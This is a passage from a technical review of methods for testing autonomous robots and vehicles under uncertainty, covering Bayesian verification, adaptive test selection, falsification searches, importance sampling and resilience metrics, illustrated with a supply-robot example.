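Before the 50th mission, these ranges gave the vehicle a probability between 0.857 and 0.961 of completing it and between about 0.0008 and 0.0016 of failing catastrophically. During the mission, the vehicle's monitor updated the eight parameters at every step and recalculated both probabilities. A vehicle has limited power for these calculations, so the researchers derived the formulas in advance and the onboard program only had to put in the new numbers. If a requirement no longer held, the vehicle could abort or restart with another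 policy.

In the first 100 steps, the ranges for both mission probabilities widened, even though the true values had not changed. This was partly because the vehicle had not yet found the panel at its first search speed. It did so at step 101, and the ranges narrowed. Early false alarms like this are to be expected, because a few results can conflict with a correct belief by chance, as when a fair coin lands heads three times in a row.

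The study describes two situations in which the conflict should last, but doesn't simulate either. In the first, a large body of muddy water raises the chance that the vehicle returns from low visibility to normal searching, from 0.3 to 0.8, and the range for that one parameter keeps widening. In the second, the sensors fail to detect the mud, so the vehicle treats its state as normal searching and goes too fast to find anything. It keeps recording searching steps without finding the panel or entering low visibility. This contradicts the priors for four parameters at once, which suggests that the vehicle has misidentified its state.

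After enough data, a persistent conflict between the prior and the trial results can no longer be seen in the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. In the supply robot's example, suppose the success rate on wet ground stays at 60%. The gap starts at 0.10, peaks at about 0.17 after about 14 crossings, and returns to 0.10 after 90. From then on, it is narrower than before the trials. By that time, the estimates have moved close to 0.6, which is right for the wet ground, but a tester who looks only at the gap would miss the conflict. She should record the gap at its widest, or compare the latest estimates with the original prior.

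### Failures that have never happened

The eighth parameter, the probability of catastrophic failure, needs a different method because there are usually no failures to count. If one does occur, engineers redesign the robot, and the old data no longer apply. The data therefore always consist of trials without a catastrophe, and the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* deals with this by asking for less. The user states only a confidence c that this kind of failure is impossible, and the method looks for the prior that agrees with this statement and gives the worst estimate. After n exposures without a failure, the estimated probability is at most

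[(1 − c) / c] · [1 / (n + 1)] · [1 − 1 / (n + 1)]ⁿ.

If c is 90% and n is 1,000, the bound is about 0.00004. If c is 50%, it is about 0.00037, nine times as high. The method uses conservative assumptions for everything the user does not specify, but it does not adjust her stated confidence, so an engineer who is too sure that a failure is impossible will get a bound that is too low.

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* extends the approach to events that occur at an unknown rate over time. The user gives the probability that the rate lies in each of several bands, such as those used in safety standards to grade critical functions. The method returns the lowest and highest estimates of the rate across all priors that fit these probabilities. The lowest estimate is useful for events that engineers want to happen, such as the robot completing a difficult task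 it has never attempted, because a low rate is the pessimistic case for such events.

### Choosing the next test by what it will teach

The tester can also choose each trial for what she is likely to learn from it, rather than taking whatever trials the campaign provides. Camilli, Gargantini and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Exploration in Model-based Testing*, study how to do this for software. In model-based testing, a program chooses inputs from a model of the system, runs them, and checks whether the model allows the outputs. Here the model is an MDP in which some transition probabilities are uncertain, such as the probability that a home security system fails to sense an intruder.

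The tester gives each uncertain group of transitions a Dirichlet prior, which generalizes the Beta distribution to any number of outcomes. For each group, the program computes the policy that reaches it most easily. At each step of testing, it chooses at random among actions that lead towards different groups, with weights that depend on the strategy.

The baseline, "flat", gives the same weight to every action that leads towards an uncertain group. "History" favours groups that earlier tests visited less often. "Distance" favours groups with the widest 95% credible regions (a group's 95% credible region is the smallest region that holds 95% of the posterior probability). "Frequency" favours groups that the system will use most in operation. Camilli and colleagues also tried weighted mixtures of distance and frequency.

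They compared the strategies on the security system, a remote health-care service and an online shop, with 2,000 tests per run and 100 runs for each strategy. To create faults, they shifted the true probabilities by between 0.02 and 0.08. A strategy detected a fault if the updated interval excluded the original belief. The detection rates were:

| Strategy | Security system | Health-care service | Online shop |
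|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 28% | 39% | 57% |
| History | 37% | 42% | 72% |
| Distance | 73% | 56% | 84% |
| Frequency | 36% | 44% | 75% |

Distance also gave the most accurate estimates. Its average relative error was between 9% and 23%, compared with more than 50% for the flat strategy.

The three systems are small, with 9 to 12 states each, so Camilli and colleagues also generated nine artificial models with up to 10,000 transitions. The flat strategy left the widest credible regions in 85% of those experiments, and the best alternative made them up to 2.65 times narrower. The advantage was largest when few transitions were uncertain and many actions were available, because equal weights then waste more tests. Among the three simple alternatives, distance was usually best when the tester knew equally little about every parameter. When she already knew half of them better than the rest,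 frequency was best in two thirds of the experiments with 20% or 80% of transitions uncertain, but distance was better when 50% were uncertain.

The success of the frequency strategy shows little about the value of testing what users do most, because Camilli and colleagues set the usage frequencies in these experiments in proportion to the width of the prior credible regions. The frequency strategy therefore concentrated on whatever was most uncertain at the start, while the distance strategy kept adjusting to whatever was most uncertain at each point.

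A wide interval isn't always worth narrowing. The supply robot's interval for wet ground is about twice as wide as the one for dry ground, so the distance strategy would put about two thirds of the next crossings on wet ground. But the wet interval ends at 0.83, below the break-even value of 0.849, so the choice of route B on wet days is nearly settled. Learning θ exactly before choosing a route would add, on average, less than one success per 1,000 missions on wet ground, and about 35 on dry ground, where the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. If the test is meant to choose a route, the tester should make the next crossings on dry ground.

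### Stopping when the requirement is settled

In *Model-based Testing under Parametric Variability of Uncertain Beliefs*, Camilli and Russo use PRISM before testing to find the boxes in parameter space where the system meets all its requirements. During testing, they update a credible interval for every uncertain parameter and compare the intervals with the boxes. The system passes if all the intervals fit inside one box. It fails if, for every box, at least one parameter's interval lies completely outside the box's range for that parameter. Otherwise testing continues, with more weight on the parameters that have the widest intervals.

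In one example, the tester has watched the security system start up 50 times. It succeeded 47 times, failed to initialise its sensors twice, and needed outside assistance once. These counts give an interval of 0.87 to 0.99 for the probability of success. After another 100 starts, 93 of them successful, the interval narrows to between 0.89 and 0.97.

To meet the earlier requirement for route A, the supply robot needs a θ of at least 0.849. The dry interval contains that value, so testing continues. The wet interval lies below it, so ten crossings are enough to conclude that the robot does not meet the requirement on wet ground.

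How long testing lasts depends mainly on how close the true parameter values are to the border. The tester needs roughly 80 crossings to show that θ is above the break-even value if the difference is 0.08, but about 5,000 if it is 0.01. Camilli and Russo found the same pattern when they varied the distance between the true parameters and the edge of the safe region. Each time they halved the distance, the variance of the number of tests rose about tenfold. In the hardest case, with every parameter uncertain and a distance of 0.01, their method needed up to 9,000 tests.

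It gave the right verdict in all the experiments. With the same number of tests in that hardest case, random testing gave the wrong verdict 96% of the time and the flat strategy 90% of the time. All the experiments used versions of the same security system, so the margins may differ for other systems. The rule also checks the intervals repeatedly and stops the test as soon as they lie entirely on one side of the border, which makes it more likely that a chance result will end the test early. A 95% interval at the moment of stopping therefore doesn't guarantee that only 5% of verdicts will be wrong.

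### Deciding whether to test or release

When trials can hurt people, the tester also has to consider that harm. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) model the decision of how much to test as a separate MDP. The state is the manufacturer's belief about the system, and the action is the number of tests to run in the next quarter. They had self-driving cars in mind, where a test means driving a fixed distance and a hazardous event might be a crash.

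The unknown parameter is λ, the expected number of hazardous events per test. The belief about λ is a Gamma(α, β) distribution with mean α/β. The Gamma distribution is used here for event rates in the same way that the Beta distribution is used for success probabilities. After n tests with k events, the belief becomes Gamma(α + k, β + n). The number of events and the number of tests therefore summarize the whole test history, which makes it possible to compute the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last quarter.

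The manufacturer may release the system once the probability that λ is below the regulator's limit reaches a threshold such as 95%. Reaching this threshold earns a reward of η, a number between 0 and 1, and each hazardous event before then carries a penalty of 1 − η. If η is 0.95, the reward equals the total penalty for 19 hazardous events.

The main result is that a manufacturer should test most when it has seen few hazardous events but hasn't yet run enough tests to be confident. In the basic version of the model, it should stop if the observed rate is above the limit. Morton and colleagues calculated that, for a manufacturer to make one last attempt in that situation, a release would have to be worth 350 hazardous events if the required confidence is 90%, and more than 25,000 if it is 99%. Continuing despite a bad record can make sense over several quarters if engineers are likely to improve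 the system, or if few tests have been run and there is strong outside evidence that the system is safe.

This policy suits a manufacturer that wants to prove its system safe. The reward gives no credit for discovering that the system is unsafe, so when the record is bad, the best action is often to stop testing and leave the rate uncertain. A regulator who wants to know the rate would need a different reward. Morton and colleagues also leave out the cost of the tests and assume that testing covers all operating conditions evenly, so a manufacturer could reach the release point sooner by driving mostly on easy roads.

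The strongest objection is that the number of tests needed depends heavily on the prior. In their examples, Morton and colleagues use one prior with a mean of 0.5 events per test and a variance of 0.1, with a limit of one event per test. The probability that the system is safe enough is then 92.5% before any testing, and a single test without an event raises it above 95%. If the prior mean is 1 instead, with the same variance, the manufacturer needs six tests without an event to exceed 95%.

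Morton and colleagues intend the prior to have this effect, since it lets a manufacturer with good evidence from elsewhere do less testing on public roads. They say that anyone who uses the model seriously must be able to justify the prior. They suggest basing it on similar systems, more frequent kinds of hazardous events, or simulation. But the value of simulated miles depends on how well the simulator predicts events on the road, and whoever sets the prior has to express that judgement as a single number, the variance. A regulator can at least ask how many tests the system would need under a less favourable prior.

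## How do testers find the conditions in which the system fails?

In stress testing, the tester searches for conditions, or values of θ, at which the success curve is low, and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. She may want the lowest point of the curve, or just one value at which the system violates its requirement. Engineers call the search for such a value falsification, because a single example disproves the claim that the system always meets the requirement. When the requirement is a probability, one failed run doesn't prove a violation. If route A has to succeed 72% of the time, the tester needs repeated trials at the suspect value of θ before she can conclude that it doesn't.

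She may also want to find the performance boundaries, the places in the parameter space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. Suppose the supply robot crosses a gully 95% of the time in up to 12 mm of rain per hour, but in heavier rain the ground gives way and the robot succeeds only 40% of the time. Testing every 1 mm from 0 to 20 mm, with 50 trials at each of the 21 settings, takes 1,050 trials, and 950 of them are at settings other than 12 and 13 mm, the two next to the boundary. If she instead starts with 0 and 20 mm and keeps halving the interval that contains the drop, she needs only seven settings, or 350 trials, to locate the boundary to within about 0.6 mm.

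An even sweep over several conditions is just as wasteful. If each has 20 levels, a flat boundary between passing and failing crosses only about one in 20 grid cells.

However, halving can miss a second problem. Suppose the robot also gets stuck between 4 and 6 mm, because thin mud is slippery. The tester would see good results at 0 and 10 mm, concentrate on heavier rain and never find this problem, whereas the even sweep would have revealed it. A good search therefore includes some trials away from the boundaries the tester has already found.

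### The boundaries of an underwater vehicle

*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), software from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. RAPT runs simulated missions to find a few scenarios that are worth the cost of a field test. The simulated vehicle has to reach one or more waypoints, avoid obstacles and no-go areas, and get to a recovery point before its fuel runs out. In one example, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale makes the difference between a collision and a safe return without reaching the waypoint.

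The tester first decides what to vary, such as obstacle positions or ocean currents, and how to score a run. The scores form a tree. The top level has two yes-or-no scores, mission success and safety success, which give four possible outcomes. The next level has scores for parts of the mission, such as waypoints, obstacles and recovery, and the bottom level has measurements such as the closest distance to each obstacle. Thresholds and logical rules turn the measurements into the scores above them. For example, the vehicle must come within a certain distance of every waypoint to succeed at the mission.

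RAPT then chooses scenarios one at a time. It uses the completed runs to build a surrogate model, an approximation that takes little compute and predicts the scores of scenarios RAPT hasn't simulated. The version that worked best picks scenarios that have high predicted variance and are far from any earlier scenario. Variance is high where neighbouring scenarios had different outcomes, so the first criterion steers the search towards the boundaries between outcomes, while the second keeps it exploring.

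After the runs, RAPT groups them by outcome and looks for pairs of neighbouring scenarios in different groups. The scenarios in each pair are nearly identical but have different results, which helps engineers find the cause.

Earlier work on RAPT assumed that a scenario always has the same outcome. To see what happens without this assumption, Mullins and colleagues added ocean currents and drift in the navigation system. The vehicle's sonar can detect obstacles but not no-go areas, so the vehicle has to use its estimate of its own position to avoid those areas. The researchers generated 40,000 scenarios by varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each scenario ten times. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely, then stayed safe but failed the mission, then completed the mission but broke a safety rule. With this much randomness,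 neighbouring scenarios can have different outcomes purely by chance.

One study measured how randomness in test outcomes affects an adaptive search, using artificial functions whose true boundaries were known. The chance of recording the wrong outcome was one half at the boundary and fell with distance from it. The study compared the adaptive search with a Sobol design, which spreads its points evenly, on two measures: the share of samples that fell within 0.01 units of a boundary, and the share of the boundary that the samples covered. The adaptive search located the boundaries more tightly, but its advantage shrank as the zone of random outcomes widened. When that zone had a standard deviation of 0.35, nearly the whole space was unpredictable, and the adaptive search spread its samples just as the Sobol design did.

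The same thing happened in the vehicle simulation. With no navigation drift, the boundaries were clear lines. They broadened at a drift of 0.3 m/s, and as the drift increased further, the whole testing space eventually counted as a boundary.

Mullins and colleagues grouped runs by measurements instead of yes-or-no scores, because a small drift into a no-go area can change a vehicle's safety score from success to failure even though its route has hardly changed. The vehicle's distance from the waypoint changes much more when it abandons its task and returns home than when it drifts slightly. Since the tester may not know in advance which measurement will be useful, the program first groups the runs by the top-level scores, then divides each group by the scores one level down, and so on. It can then merge the small groups to recover the boundaries for any single measurement. This took about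 20 seconds for 66 measurements, compared with about two hours for the earlier method.

To test how well the boundaries separated the outcomes, they trained a classifier on each set. The classifier's error rose with the drift for the yes-or-no scores, until it did no better than chance, but stayed constant for the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point. In an example pair from the yes-or-no scores, the vehicle behaved the same way in both runs but touched a no-go area in only one. In a pair from the distances, it decided differently about when to head for the recovery point.

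These stable boundaries show where the vehicle's decisions change, not where it succeeds. They stayed in place even when the drift was so large that the vehicle consistently missed its target, so a tester who looked only at the boundaries could conclude that drift does no harm. Together, the boundaries and the success rates show that the fault lies in the navigation and not in the decisions, at least for this one simulated vehicle.

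### Falsification with many obstacles

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding a single failure with as little simulation as possible. The method divides the environment into parameters and elements. Parameters, such as the shape of a road, affect the system everywhere. Elements are local additions, such as obstacles, which the system may detect only from nearby. In the supply robot's valley, rainfall would be a parameter and a fallen tree would be an element.

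Testers can save computation when changing a parameter affects only the later part of a simulated run. If the tester moves an obstacle near the end of a track, the simulated car drives exactly as before until its sensor would first register the difference. The simulator can reuse the run up to that point and recalculate only the rest. A change in rainfall affects the whole run, so the simulator has to recalculate all of it.

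The search starts with one environment and builds a tree of variations. At each step, it picks an environment from the tree, moves some of the obstacles and simulates the part of the run that changes. It can pick at random or favour the environment in which the car came closest to a collision. It can also use some steps to try environments unlike the earlier ones.

The test system was a simulated car steered by a neural network, on a winding track with three round obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues ran each of eight search methods 20 times. Their baselines were uniform random placement of the obstacles, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. The genetic algorithm mixes and alters the environments that came closest to a collision, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the closest distances and uses it to choose the next environment. The average effort needed to find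 a collision was:

| Search method | Environments tried | Controller decisions simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree, random choice, obstacles placed anywhere | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree, random choice, obstacles moved locally | 134 | 6,537 |
| Tree, closest to collision first | 116 | 5,503 |
| Tree, 20% exploration | 96 | 4,703 |
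| Tree, 20% exploration, also comparing the car's paths | 89 | 4,524 |

The best version needed 61% fewer controller decisions than uniform sampling. The simplest tree, which uses no knowledge about cars or tracks, needed 38% fewer, partly because it reuses the start of each run. But with only 20 runs per method, chance could explain the smaller differences. For example, the average of 182 environments for uniform sampling has a standard error of about 40. Elimelech and colleagues also used the default settings for Bayesian optimisation, which might have done better with careful tuning.

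Uniform sampling was slow, but it can be used to estimate the failure rate. It found 20 collisions in about 3,640 environments, so the car crashes in about 0.55% of random obstacle placements, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. The same calculation for the best tree would overestimate the rate at 1.1%, because that search favoured environments likely to cause collisions. The 0.55% also applies to only one track, because all the experiments kept the track's shape and width fixed. If a global parameter such as track width is unknown, a tester would have to repeat the search at several of its values.

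### Learning where a new system fails

If similar systems have already been tested, their results can guide the search from the start. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on the successes and failures of other agents. This surrogate predicts how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. Its predictions may be wrong for the agent under test, so the method corrects them as results come in. "Resilience" in the title refers to the test method's ability to adjust to new agents, and the study doesn't measure how well the agents recover from trouble.

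The tester draws a fixed share ε of the test cases from the distribution expected in use, which Yang and colleagues call the naturalistic distribution. She draws the rest from the same distribution but keeps only cases for which the surrogate predicts a failure probability above a threshold, such as 0.5. After every 5,000 tests, the program retrains the surrogate on the new results.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, three predators chase a prey. In another, three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, and in the third, a two-legged walker has to cross pits, stumps and grass. Yang and colleagues measured the surrogate's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when it ranks failing cases above the others. They also tried a method for small test budgets, which leaves three surrogates as they are and learns only how much weight to give each. The average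 precision was:

| Task | Before testing | Retrained, 10,000 tests | Retrained, 150,000 tests | Weighted mixture, 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Reaching landmarks | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.592 | 0.541 |
| Walker | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.267 | 0.223 |

The mixture's results are less impressive than they look because one of its three surrogates came from the agent under test, and the weights moved towards it. On the first two tasks, that surrogate alone scored 0.151 and 0.668 before any further testing, better than the mixture after 10,000 tests. The experiment shows that the method can pick out a good surrogate from a set that contains one, but a tester with a new robot may have no such surrogate.

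Retraining also made the search narrower. In the predator task with ε at 0.2, before testing, about 6% of the cases the surrogate flagged were real failures, and it flagged 56% of all failures. After 150,000 tests, 25% of the flagged cases were real failures, but it flagged only 24% of all failures. With ε at 0, it flagged 10% of all failures, because the search kept returning to the kinds of failure it had already found. With ε at 0.5, it flagged 42%, but 15% of the flagged cases were real failures. A tester who wants a long list of failures should therefore use a smaller ε than one who wants to know all the ways the system can fail.

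Yang and colleagues report that their search produced a higher failure rate than random testing on all three tasks. They don't compare it with other adaptive methods such as RAPT. They needed 500,000 to a million labelled cases to train each starting surrogate, which is realistic only in simulation.

### Changing the values during a run

All these searches set the conditions before a run and keep them fixed. In *Testing Self-Healing Cyber-Physical Systems under Uncertainty*, Ma, Ali and colleagues (2018) change uncertain values while the system is running. They test self-healing systems, which detect faults during operation and recover from them. The tester deliberately triggers the recovery, for example by simulating an aircraft on a collision course with a drone, and looks for flaws in how the system responds.

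The uncertain values are errors in sensors and motors, such as a GPS error of up to 2.5 m in either direction. The drone's controller reads its sensors 400 times a second, so one second of flight involves 400 values for each source of error. Trying random sequences of these values is unlikely to expose a flaw that depends on several errors occurring at the right moments.

The search uses a score called fragility, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the system breaks a rule. Suppose the drone must stay more than 10 m from another aircraft. At a distance of d metres, the fragility is

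1 − (d − 10 + 1) / (d − 10 + 2),

which is 0.14 at 15 m and 0.33 at 11 m. The program first learns which sequence of commands brings the system to its most fragile state, using random errors. It then repeats those commands and trains a small neural network to choose the errors. The network receives the system's current state and produces the errors for the next moment. Whenever a run reaches a new highest fragility, the program adjusts the network to make that sequence of errors more likely.

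In one case, the drone is flying forward and to the left when an aircraft approaches from the same side. The drone has to reverse direction, which takes longer than other turns, and badly timed errors can then lead to a collision. Testers can find this flaw only by combining the right commands with the right errors.

Ma and colleagues tested nine self-healing behaviours in open-source control software for a copter, a plane and a ground vehicle, with eight sources of error. They used three testing times, from 72 to 216 hours, and three error ranges, at 80%, 100% and 120% of those in the product specifications. They tested each of the 81 combinations of behaviour, time and error range ten times. They compared four approaches, which combined two ways of choosing commands with two ways of choosing errors. The program either learned which commands to choose or chose them to cover the model evenly,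 and it either learned which errors to choose or drew them at random.

Learning both the commands and the errors found significantly more flaws than every other approach in 73 of the 81 settings. In those 73, it found over 70% of the known flaws, while the others found at most 17%. Known flaws are those that at least one approach found, so the share of all flaws may be lower. With 144 hours and the standard ranges of errors, learning both found an average of 1.6 flaws per behaviour, compared with 0.1 for learned commands with random errors and almost none for the two approaches with evenly chosen commands.

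The low figure for random errors also suggests that ordinary sensor noise rarely exposes these flaws. The neural network selects each error based on the drone's state, but real GPS noise doesn't depend on that state. A sequence of errors may be extremely unlikely even when each error is within the specified range. Engineers can therefore fix the flaws that Ma and colleagues found, but the results don't show how often those flaws would cause an accident.

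### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

The share of failures in a search depends on how hard the search looked for them. To estimate how often the system will fail in use, the tester can use importance sampling. She needs to know p(θ), the probability of each parameter value in use, and q(θ), the probability with which her search drew it. Each trial then gets the weight

w(θ) = p(θ) / q(θ),

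and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials divided by the total number of trials. Values that the search tried too often get weights below 1, and values that it neglected get weights above 1.

Suppose the supply robot always takes route A, where the chance of failure is 1 − θ². The tester runs 1,000 trials, most of them on soaked ground:

| Ground | θ | Share in use, p | Share in search, q | Weight | Trials | Failures | Weighted failures |
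|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soaked | 0.6 | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 800 | 512 | 32 |
| Damp | 0.8 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 100 | 36 | 54 |
| Dry | 0.95 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 100 | 10 | 80 |

The robot failed in 558 trials, or 56%. The weighted failures add up to 166, so the estimated failure rate in use is 16.6%, close to the true value of 16.4%. The tester can use the same records for another valley by changing p. If the ground there is soaked 20% of the time, damp 30% and dry 50%, the estimate is 28.6%.

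In this case the search made the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 trials drawn from p, because each of the few failures on dry ground counts eight times. Importance sampling is most useful when failures occur mainly in rare conditions. Suppose storms affect one mission in 1,000, and the robot fails in half of those missions and in no others. Its failure rate is 0.05%, and 1,000 ordinary trials have a 61% chance of including no failures. If the tester runs half of her trials in storms, she sees about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. Her estimate is still about 0.05%, with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points.

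That small error rests on the assumption that the robot never fails outside storms. The other 500 trials, all successful, show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate outside storms is below 0.6%, 12 times the estimate. A search that runs too few trials in ordinary conditions can therefore give a precise estimate that is far too low. If it never tries some conditions, weighting the trials cannot account for failures there.

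Yang and colleagues limit the weights by always drawing a share ε of the cases from the naturalistic distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε at 0.2, the largest possible weight is 5. They use the weights to correct the training of their surrogates and don't report a failure rate for the agents in use.

Many searches don't produce usable weights. A program that always picks the most promising scenario isn't drawing from any distribution q, so its scenarios can't be weighted. Long sequences cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its values. Suppose a program like Ma and colleagues' chooses 400 error values in a second, and each is only 10% less likely in ordinary use than in the search. The weight of that second is 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Almost every run then adds almost nothing to the estimate, which is determined by a few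 unusual runs.

The tester also has to know the distribution p, which a declared range doesn't specify. If she has only a set of possible distributions, she can report the lowest and highest failure rates they give.

### Are the failures fair?

Critics object that a search for failures tends to find situations that no system could handle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) claim in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods of testing self-driving cars with critical scenarios don't account for what a car can physically do, and so lead testers to reject it without good reason. For example, some methods make other cars cut in suddenly or break traffic rules aggressively. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. If another car pulls in and stops 10 m ahead with no room to steer around it, the cars will collide however good the software is, so testers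 can't judge the software by the collision.

Li and colleagues propose that even the hardest test should leave the vehicle some feasible way to succeed within its normal operating conditions. A tester can apply this to the supply robot by comparing its choice with the best available policy. At a θ of 0.6, route A succeeds only 36% of the time, but route B would have succeeded 72% of the time, so taking route A was a bad choice. If a landslide has closed route B, no policy could have done better than 36%, so the failures aren't the software's fault, though they are still a reason not to send the robot into those conditions. The tester should keep such cases but report them separately from failures that a better policy would have avoided.

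This reply works less well when nobody knows the best possible policy. Elimelech and colleagues count every collision as a failure, whether or not a better driver could have avoided it. To identify the avoidable collisions, a tester could give a planner full knowledge of the obstacles and see whether it finds a safe path. If it does, the failure is fair in Li and colleagues' sense, although a car that senses only nearby obstacles may still have lacked the information to choose that path. If the planner finds no path, a safe one may still exist, because the planner may not be good enough to find it.

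A test can also be too easy to be informative. Li and colleagues describe a car approaching a green light, close enough and fast enough to drive through without slowing down. It passes the test whether it drives carefully or recklessly. They want tests in which the car must visibly change its behaviour to succeed.

They also question two assumptions that testers often make when they generalise from a few results. One is that a system that passes a hard test would pass easier ones. The other is that a system that completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots that they tested violated these assumptions. A search that halves an interval relies on the first, since it treats a success at 10 mm of rain as evidence that lighter rain is safe. The tester needs some trials in the easy region to check that assumption.

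The criteria that guide a search can also be arbitrary. Ma and colleagues' fragility formula gives the same score to a drone that is 5 m from breaking a distance rule and one that is 5 degrees from breaking an angle rule, although the first may be in much greater danger. Whether this matters depends on how the tester uses the criterion. Elimelech and colleagues' search uses the distance to a collision only to choose where to look next, and a failure still requires a real collision, so a poor criterion slows the search but can't create false failures. In RAPT, the scores also determine what counts as a boundary, so a badly chosen threshold can produce a boundary of no practical importance. Mullins and colleagues leave the choice of scores to mission experts and expect them to revise it after seeing the results. A tester can also repeat the search with a second reasonable criterion to check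 for kinds of failure that the first search missed.

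## How is resilience measured across a sweep?

Searching for failures gives the tester a list of conditions in which a robot fails. To compare two robots, or to decide whether one is fit for a particular valley, she also needs to measure how well each performs across the whole declared range and how it responds when conditions change during a mission.

Engineers call these qualities reliability, robustness and resilience. NIST's risk-management framework for AI, following an international standard, defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. The supply robot's 95% success rate on the dry range measures its reliability. Robustness is the ability to keep performing under other conditions, such as wet ground, that stay fixed during a trial. Resilience also covers conditions that change during the mission. If a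 storm soaks the valley while the robot is working, a resilient robot may lose some performance, but it adapts and recovers.

Authors disagree about what all three words mean. *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience*, from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of US universities, includes a definition of resilience as providing the required capability despite adversity. A robot that keeps delivering enough crates in a storm meets this definition even if it never gets back to full speed. It wouldn't meet the definition in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which requires recovering full capability in a time that suits the mission.

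In *Robustness Metrics*, a study of water planning, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) treat reliability and resilience as measures of performance around one expected future, and robustness as a measure calculated across many possible futures. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) treats robustness as one part of resilience. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey ways to evaluate AI agents under five headings. They put robustness next to consistency, and resilience is not one of the headings.

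Gorman and Payne (2019) argue in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* that reliability and resilience can't be separated for an autonomous ship. An ordinary reliability figure assumes that a user keeps the machine within its stated conditions. A ship with nobody on board has to detect and handle bad conditions itself, so they want its reliability figure to include how it detects disturbances, reacts and recovers. Because "resilience" has so many meanings, a reader should check which conditions the tester varied and whether they changed during a trial.

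### What can be read off the success curve

The two-route example shows how the main measures work when θ stays fixed during each trial. The "best" column is for a policy that knows θ and picks the better route.

| θ | Always A | Always B | Best | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 |
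| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |

Worst-case success is the lowest point of the curve, which is 0.36 for a robot that always takes route A and 0.72 for one that always takes route B. In a real sweep, the lowest observed rate tends to be too low, because the tester picks it after seeing the results. If a robot's true success rate is 90% at each of 25 settings and the tester runs 50 trials at each, there is a 46% chance that the robot will succeed in 80% or fewer of its trials in at least one setting. She should therefore run new trials at the setting that looks worst and use only those to estimate the success rate there.

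Coverage is the share of the parameter range in which the system meets its requirement. If the requirement is a 72% success rate, always taking A covers 29% of the declared range and always taking B covers all of it. If the requirement rises to 75%, A still covers 24%, but B covers nothing. Coverage doesn't measure the size of a shortfall, so under either requirement, a robot that succeeds 71% of the time across the whole range has zero coverage, the same as one that always fails.

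The slope of the success curve is the change in success probability per unit of θ. For route A it is 2θ, so a fall of 0.01 in θ lowers the success probability by between 1.2 and 1.9 percentage points. Route B has a slope of zero, but a zero slope doesn't mean the robot succeeds, since a robot that never leaves the depot has one too. Slopes are also hard to estimate. With 50 trials at a θ of 0.6 and 50 at 0.7, the expected estimate for route A is about 1.3, with a standard error of about 1.0.

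A review of design methods, also titled *Robustness Metrics*, found 38 distinct robustness measures in 108 publications. It sorts them into four classes, which cover sensitivity, the size of the feasible design space, the expected value and spread of performance, and the probability of compliance. Slope is a measure of sensitivity, and coverage is a measure of the probability of compliance.

### Weak systems and hard environments

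Regret is the gap between the system's success probability and that of the best policy when θ is known. In the two-route example, the maximum regret is 0.36 for always taking A, at θ = 0.6, and about 0.18 for always taking B, at θ = 0.95.

A low success rate can come from a weak system or a hard environment, and regret helps to separate them. Suppose a robot completes 40% of its missions in a clay valley and 60% in a gravel valley, while the best policy would complete 42% on clay and 90% on gravel. The regret is 0.02 on clay and 0.30 on gravel, so better decisions could help much more on gravel, even though the robot already succeeds more often there. They would hardly help on clay. To do much better there, the engineers would have to change the robot itself, because this kind of regret compares policies for the same wheels and motor.

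Outside simulation, the tester seldom knows θ or the best policy for it. She can instead compare each system with the best one she tested, but then the result depends on which systems she included. Suppose a wheeled robot succeeds 90% of the time on dry ground and 50% on wet, and a tracked robot 70% and 65%. The wheeled robot has the lower maximum regret, 0.15 against 0.20. If the tester adds a hovercraft that succeeds 30% of the time on dry ground and 80% on wet, the wheeled robot's maximum regret rises to 0.30, while the tracked robot's stays at 0.20. The ranking of the two robots reverses even though neither has changed and the hovercraft has the highest maximum regret, 0.60.

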